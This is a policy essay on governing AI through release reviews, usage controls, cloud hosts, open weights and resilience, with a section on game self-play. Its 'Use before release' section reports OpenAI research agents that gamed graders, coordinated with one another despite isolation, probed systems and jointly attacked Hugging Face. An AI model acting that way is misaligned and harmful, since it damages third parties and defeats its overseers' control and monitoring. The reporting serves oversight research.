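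Governments could require tests before release, checks on the first users or a waiting period. The United States has moved towards such a system without publishing its rules. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models but does not let the agencies block a launch. The White House finalised the details in August but had still not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although it was unclear which models it covered.

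Companies have good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model and approved their access. A government can therefore restrict a model quickly. But without published criteria, developers can't tell in advance what they must do, and the public can't judge whether officials acted for safety or for some other reason.

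### The developer's own interface

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Most people use such a model through the developer's app or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers. The developer can identify customers, log and filter their requests, and suspend their accounts. A government could require any of these measures.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Logs helped Anthropic stop the campaign. It closed the hackers' accounts and warned the victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

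Courts can also hold a developer liable for harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before his suicide. The company later settled, so the case produced no final ruling on who was responsible. Liability does not require anyone to inspect the training data beforehand, but the plaintiff has to show what caused the harm.

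### Cloud hosts

Many businesses use models through a cloud company, which can set its own conditions. AWS limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations on an approved list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Google Cloud keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use Mythos, Fable or recent Opus models, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. The developer can't switch off this retention, which gives Google a second chance to notice misuse.

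Checking the people who use models is harder than checking those who rent chips to train them. There are far more users, and many of their requests are small and automated. A suspended customer can try another host, or spread requests over several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Hosts could share the names of suspended customers, but Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

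### App stores, business platforms and government buyers

Apple and Google control the main app stores. They can make developers identify themselves and meet privacy or age rules, and can remove apps that break those rules. Removal slows the spread of an app but does little to stop determined users. In February 2025, DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores at the urging of the country's data protection regulator, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website remained available. The app returned to the stores in April.

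Business platforms decide which AI services can reach their customers or connect to their software. Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, while its own assistant remained in the app. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the rule in December 2025. Platforms can keep an AI service out, but they may do so to protect their own products. A government that relied on them for safety would have to watch for this.

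Government agencies can require tests, logging and incident reports in their contracts, and stop buying from a company that doesn't comply. But they can also use this power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

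### Which controls work now, and against whom

Ansari examined 20 ways of governing models at the time of use and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already sell. These include identity checks, usage records, output filters, request limits, and suspension. A regulator could require basic versions of these fairly soon.

It is harder to prove to an outsider which model produced an answer. Ansari estimates that secure hardware could make this possible within two or three years, but no major provider yet offers it for ordinary requests. Cryptographic proofs would be stronger but are still far too slow for leading models.

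Existing technology may still fail against a capable opponent. Ansari rated each method against opponents with different resources:

| Opponent | Methods rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| State running the model on its own servers | 0 |

These are one researcher's judgements, based largely on providers' documentation. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the methods were, and gave five of them the same rating. The overall pattern is still plausible, because most of the methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. They are suited to controlling the many people who might misuse a commercial service, but not a government that has its own copy of the model.

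### When each answer needs a lot of computing

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if leading performance comes to depend on letting a model reason for longer or try many solutions, it will matter somewhat less who holds the weights and more who has the chips to run them. An earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

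effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computing per answer

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computing for each answer performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since its effective training is 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. Someone who steals or downloads the weights gets that performance only for as long as they can pay for the computing. Chip controls and customer checks at cloud companies could therefore still restrain them, especially if they wanted to use the model at scale.

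The argument is weaker for someone who needs only a few answers, as Ord acknowledges. A criminal looking for help with one weapon might easily afford them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives some prices. An attempt to break into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would cost less than $1,200.

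Ord also warns that companies can spread this computing across many smaller data centres, which makes customer checks and chip controls less effective. A developer might also do the heavy computing during training instead, then distil the results into a model that reaches the same answers quickly. If that works well, much of the benefit of the extra computing ends up in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can use it without doing that computing themselves.

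### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its control over how people use the model. It can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own machines, or take back their copies. AISI notes that users with the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Restricting a closed model limits access to its abilities only until open models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on broader tests.

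| Tester | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, summer | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same correction would raise the estimate to seven or eight months, close to CAISI's figure. However, some of the extra gap on private tests may come from faults at the companies that host open models for the testers.

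A high place in a general ranking is also a poor measure of a model's dangerous abilities. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8 in one such ranking. The British and American institutes tested its hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. An open model can therefore be useful to some attackers before it matches the best closed one.

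Supporters of control at the point of use can reply that open models still need computers to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users will rent these chips from a cloud company, which can check who they are and what they do. This helps for a while, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models from a year or less before.

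Testing before publication matters more for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But the US review doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The open models with the strongest hacking results in these tests came from Chinese companies, which can publish weights without American approval.

Open models help defenders too. In July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because criminal gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals take longer to change theirs.

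### Use before release

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap, because it began inside OpenAI during tests of how well several models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in August.

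*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but expected the grader to notice. They attacked mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had got their answers.

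The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board at its height quickly joined in. They thought it would help the group, and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The investigators spent six days on site and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said it had made no important redactions beyond those they disclosed. They didn't investigate how OpenAI had responded to the attack or check its separate account of events.

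Controls on customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. OpenAI had also given its own tests weaker protection than its products. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in the setup that ChatGPT customers use. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Instead, the company learned of the breach about a week late, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

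This gap grows when models generate their own training data. Every training rollout is a use of the model, so a developer may have run a model millions of times before any customer uses it. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

One solution is to start legal duties when developers use a model internally, requiring them to isolate powerful models, monitor them, keep logs and report serious incidents. OpenAI has since adopted some of these measures. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A government could make such rules compulsory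 for every leading developer. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Existing law covers only part of this. Ord reads the EU's extra duties for the most capable models as starting when a company puts the model on the European market, but the legal analysis Ansari cites finds that the AI Act also covers systems used internally. Ord wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on risks from internal use, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue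 that the attack on Hugging Face was neither. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had instead sued OpenAI over inadequate safeguards.

Developers sometimes have to turn safeguards off, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But they can keep the model isolated and monitor its activity while they do this. OpenAI says its new precautions have significantly delayed its research, and such delays give competing companies some reason to take fewer precautions. When a developer runs a model in its own data centre, inspectors would also have no customers or outside hosts to question, so they would need access to the developer's logs and to employees who were free to talk to them.

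## The case for resilience where no input can be controlled for long

Advocates of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, doubt that controls on inputs can last. A government can restrict chips, data, researchers or access to a closed model, but a given AI ability costs less to reproduce each year, and eventually someone beyond the government's reach reproduces it. On this view, restrictions only delay the spread of such abilities, and governments should use the delay to prepare hospitals, power grids and health agencies for attackers with capable AI.

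Training costs have fallen fast. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price.

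How much this matters depends on what a government is trying to control. It can track how fast the most advanced AI is progressing by watching the few developers with the largest clusters. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to control a fixed level of ability that more people can reach every year. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares the second problem to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but eventually have to suspect anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

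### Why the gap between rich and modest developers may narrow

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model these falling costs mathematically in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that "meek" models, which developers train on a small, fixed budget, will end up almost as good as the best.

The argument starts from diminishing returns. Loss, the prediction error from which researchers calculate perplexity, falls as training compute C rises, but by less and less:

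loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Doubling C removes only about 10% of the rest.

Each dollar of computing also achieves more over time. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. A leader that also spends 3.57 times as much money each year has 14 times as much. If both start with compute C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is:

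gap = 1,070 ÷ (3.92^t × C₀)^0.155 − 1,070 ÷ (14^t × C₀)^0.155

Suppose both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP.

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Modest developer's loss | Gap | Years until the modest developer matches the leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
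| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 | 9.3 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. After that, the leader's loss is too close to 1.7 to fall much further, while the modest developer's loss can still fall. By year 10 the leader is spending 336,000 times as much for a perplexity only about 8% lower.

The gap takes the same time to reach its widest point whatever the starting budget. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. By these equations, a developer that kept spending that much would be furthest behind the leaders in 2026 and would then start to catch up.

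Gundlach and colleagues don't calculate the last column of the table, but it follows from the same equations and makes the result look less dramatic. The modest developer's delay grows by about 11 months a year even as the gap in loss shrinks. Its model becomes nearly as good as the leader's current one, but the developer takes longer and longer to match any particular model exactly. If a danger appears at a particular level of ability, a government needs to know the delay, and a shrinking gap in loss doesn't imply a shorter delay.

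The model predicts that people who run AI models without training them will catch up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so the gap shrinks quickly, and it closes completely once users can afford to run the best model. They can run it only if its developer sells access or publishes the weights.

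### The assumptions behind the result

In the model, both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. This assumption matters most when developers generate their own data. A leader that has mastered one set of tasks can generate harder ones, so it may never get stuck near a floor like the 1.7 in the equation. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model holds for AI trained on its own synthetic data. They also note that in competitive games, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away from its opponent, at least until it approaches perfect play.

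The model also uses loss as a measure of ability, although Gundlach and colleagues accept that the two may not match. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in skill. For example, arithmetic makes up a tiny share of human text, but a language model has to learn its rules to predict that share. Gundlach and colleagues find that a leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers.

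Another assumption is that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time, which is doubtful when leading companies keep their methods secret. If the exponent were 0.057, an older estimate, instead of 0.155, the gap would peak after roughly ten years. The result depends less on how fast the leader's spending grows, because extra spending achieves little once returns have diminished.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in real models. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had come much closer to the best model at any price. But when they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

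### Leaders meet new dangers first

Pilz and colleagues emphasise that the same falling costs also help the largest developers. Greater efficiency has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less, and a performance effect, because the same money buys better performance.

Suppose a model can design a new kind of cyberattack once its performance passes a certain level. The largest developer reaches that level first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then the largest developer has much better models, which it can use to find and fix the flaws that the individual's model would exploit. Pilz and colleagues think the lead may even grow, because large developers raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret.

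The two analyses disagree mainly about ceilings, the points beyond which better performance hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that recognise handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, others catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect ceilings in only some uses of AI, whereas the 1.7 in the equation acts as a ceiling on everything a model learns.

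Greater capability may always be useful in hacking, because attackers and defenders compete and even a small advantage can decide the outcome. But helping a novice make a known pathogen takes only a good enough model, and a leader's better model may not help much against that.

Toner calls the time between a danger's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", during which everyone else can prepare. This works only if the leading developer looks for the danger and tells somebody about it. Without thorough tests, people may discover a dangerous ability only after millions of users already have it. The danger may also first appear somewhere other than a large developer. The protein model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a fairly small laboratory could build a dangerous specialised biological model.

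### How long the interval lasts

Most researchers measure the delay by how long open models take to match earlier closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months for hacking.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish half the time, measured by how long people take to do them. On this measure, open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but either rate could change. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's average of four months for general ability.

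Wide availability also depends on cheap hardware, and the consumer chip in Epoch AI's comparison cost under $2,500. The comparison measured a delay of 6 to 12 months, but the delay in ordinary use may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. The tests also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that only one of four benchmarks Epoch AI graded in October passed as verified.

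These delays are far shorter than the years in the table, partly because the companies behind open models spend much more than $1,000 and partly because their users don't have to train anything. The delays therefore depend heavily on what a few companies decide to publish. Governments could try to lengthen them, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

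The figures also don't include the time before release. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in an internal model three months before selling access to it, defenders could have three more months to prepare, but only if the developer tells them.

### What resilience would involve

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences, with making models safe as only one of them, and say that resilience "must become central". They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on it.

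In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan set out the policies in more detail. They point out that when malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies rewarded people who reported flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Attackers could use the same automatic testing tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The change was painful, and for a while teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

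They would now extend this kind of defence to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. Experts would use AI to attack these systems and report the weaknesses, and governments would reward people who found flaws. Toner would also build the abilities of the newest models into defensive software before attackers could get similar models. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. These operators need to be able to keep working when their own AI fails, as well as when somebody attacks them.

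Biological defences would make it harder to use a model's advice in an attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to test whether the checks work. Toner also suggests vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money wouldn't be wasted if AI-assisted attacks turned out to be rare.

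Incident response would deal with attacks that get past defences. Toner wants plans for recovering from an economy-wide cyberattack, and Kapoor and Narayanan want early warnings that quickly reach the organisations at risk. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a hospital would probably take longer to notice such an attack.

Much of this requires institutions to work faster. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new medicines, where AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make trials faster and more efficient, rather than ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent. Faster trials would also help in an epidemic, when people need a vaccine within months.

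Governments have been slow to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries prepared for accidents and misuse will keep more of the benefits of AI, which gives governments a competitive reason to make the effort.

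Resilience appeals to AI developers partly because it costs them much less than restrictions on their products. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has made a $25 billion commitment that includes "societal resilience". That money could do a great deal of good, but hospitals and local governments would still have to do much of the work. A government shouldn't accept a developer's donation as a substitute for safeguards.

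### Harms that a society can't absorb

The most serious objection is that some harms, such as the deaths from a pandemic, are too large to recover from. Pilz and colleagues accept that some abilities may favour attackers even when defenders have better models. For example, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They want governments to prepare ways of restricting such abilities before the abilities spread.

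Defences may also take too long to put in place. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. The same slowness will hold back the defences they recommend, for example when a hospital has to replace vulnerable software. An attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

Advocates of resilience reply that restrictions would fail against the same dangers and do more damage in the process. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models, then ordinary access to capable closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. One cheaper training method could still make these restrictions useless, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. Advocates add that checks on DNA orders and dangerous materials can stop an attack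 before it causes any harm.

The case for resilience is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but not against using them to gain time, which most supporters of resilience also want to do. Toner favours keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan say tests before release could help if they give defenders more time to prepare.

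Resilience offers less protection against an AI system that escapes human control than against misuse. Toner limits the argument to misuse because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than people. Falling costs make this problem worse, because even if the leading developer decides that a model is uncontrollable and shelves it, others will eventually be able to build one like it.

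### What would settle the disagreement

Whether resilience can work depends on how long open models take to match closed ones, compared with how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find flaws in hospital software. Open models can do the same six months later, but hospitals take 18 months to fix the flaws, so they are exposed for a year. A restriction that delays the open models by three more months would remove a quarter of that exposure. Forecasting the ability six months before it first appears would remove half, provided the hospitals start work as soon as they have the forecast.

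The existing figures mostly cover one side of this comparison. To cover the other, researchers would have to record how long hospitals, utilities and health agencies take to put a defence in place once they know about a danger. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is and how well it can cope and adapt. Researchers also need to measure delays separately for each dangerous ability, starting when a developer first sees it in an internal model. If attackers routinely get an ability within months and defences take years, resilience will need strong restrictions alongside it. If important defences can be ready in time, the case for intrusive controls is much weaker.

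The pace of AI research matters too. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research, where no computer can check the answer. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, leading developers could use them to improve their own methods, pull further ahead and gain better defensive tools. But new dangers might then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them, and Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several arrive within a few years.

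## Does self-play remove the need for human data? Evidence from games

How much any of these levers can achieve depends partly on whether AI systems still need data from people. Games are the clearest test, because researchers know exactly what human data went into each program and can measure its strength in matches. The main results date from 2016 to 2022, and each program could do only one narrow task, but these results are a large part of why people expect AI to outgrow human data.

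Most of the evidence comes from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, and concerns Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround the most territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every possible continuation.

### Starting from human games

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, began by imitating people. One of its neural networks learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and got 57% of the moves right (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). DeepMind then improved the network through games against earlier versions of itself.

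A second network learned to estimate who would win. When DeepMind trained it on human games, it memorised how those games had ended and predicted the winner poorly from new positions. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which almost eliminated the problem. So even AlphaGo generated much of its own training data, though it needed human games to get started.

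The human examples also remained useful after self-play. The network that only imitated experts worked better in the finished program than the stronger network that self-play had produced. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed the network's choices to a single best one.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

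### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its network started with random weights, so its first moves were random too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, p. The other is a prediction of the result, v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
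2. The program searches ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time, it follows a line of moves, favouring those that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average score of every move along the way.
3. The program works out what share of the searches went to each move. These shares, π, are usually a better guide than p because they reflect what could happen several moves later. The program uses them to choose a move, and continues until the game ends.
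4. The rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π, and v closer to the actual result, z.

The improved network makes the next search better, and the network then learns to imitate that search. DeepMind generated games in batches of 25,000 and replaced the network playing them only when a newer one beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games.

For each position, training tries to reduce this loss:

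loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner, where z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The second term adds up −π × ln p over all the moves, and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The third term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001).

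Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search spends 20%, 70% and 10% of its time on them. The second term is then:

−(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.14

If the network learned to match the search exactly, this would fall to 0.80, the lowest value possible here. If the network also predicted +0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

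The search gives the network a lot to learn from, because it plays much better than the network does alone. DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. The final network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched ahead. The result of each game is just as important, because the rules determine it automatically and without error. Without it, the network would learn only from its own estimates.

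### From Go to chess, shogi and video games

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Programmers had previously tuned a separate program to each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which searches ahead without using the rules and instead learns from experience to predict how a game will develop.

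The table gives the figures from DeepMind's papers. GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Program | Human games used | Self-play games | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | 30 million for the second network | 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors to play | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 4.9 million in 3 days; 29 million in a separate 40-day run | 64 GPUs to train the network; 4 TPUs to play | After 3 days, beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
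| AlphaZero | None | 44 million in chess; 24 million in shogi | 5,000 TPUs to generate games; 16 to train the network | In 1,000 chess games against the leading program Stockfish, won 155 and lost 6 |
| MuZero | None | Total not given | 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network, for each board game | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi; slightly better in Go |

The AlphaZero row combines two papers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) is the source for the numbers of games, and also reports an early match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) is the source for the hardware and the 1,000-game match. The longer match is better evidence because each side had three hours per game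 instead of a minute per move.

DeepMind also compared human data with self-play directly. It trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of starting from random play. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a strong version whose training had started with human games. That result is harder to interpret because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features.

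Human games were unnecessary for Go, and imitating them produced a weaker player. But people still supplied the rules, the scoring system and a perfect simulation of the board. Even MuZero, which learned how a game worked without being given its rules, learned by playing in a simulator that supplied the legal moves on its turn and the final result.

### Computing power replaced data as the barrier

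Modern Descartes' personal essay *AlphaGo Zero* calculates that DeepMind used about 2,000 TPUs to generate the program's games, a figure missing from DeepMind's paper. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, would take one TPU 500 million seconds, or about 6,000 days, and DeepMind generated them in three days. The essay adds that Aja Huang, who worked on the program, confirmed the number of TPUs.

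Almost all of this computation went into generating data. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to play games and 16 of the same kind to train the network, so more than 98% of the chips were generating data. In the earlier example of a language model that trains on all its rollouts, generation took only a quarter of the computation. MuZero's share was much higher because it ran 800 simulations to choose each move. A compute threshold that excluded data generation would therefore miss nearly all the computation used in this kind of self-play.

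Running the finished program took much less. In a chart, DeepMind (2017) put the combined power rating of the chips used to play at more than 40,000 watts for the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, and at a tiny fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind published its methods but not its trained networks, so anyone who wanted a similar program had to repeat the training. Facebook did so with ELF OpenGo, which took 2,000 GPUs about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, according to Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The resulting program was strong enough to beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Another project, Leela Zero, built a strong program over several years without a data centre, using time that volunteers donated on their own GPUs.

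Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then made the process far cheaper. His program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on an average of about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. At about $3 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price at the time, KataGo's run would have cost around $37,000 and ELF OpenGo's nearly $2 million. Both projects used the same type of GPU, so the fiftyfold saving did not come from better chips.

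KataGo saved computing partly by searching thoroughly on only about a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, which let it finish more games with the same computing and learn from more results. It also learned to predict the score and who would control each point on the board. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, training could correct that mistake directly, whereas AlphaZero learned only that it had lost. Some of these improvements apply only to Go, so the computing needed for other kinds of self-play might not fall as quickly.

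Wu released the code and the trained networks, so other people no longer had to pay even the $37,000. KataGo kept improving with more computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training behind its later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original run.

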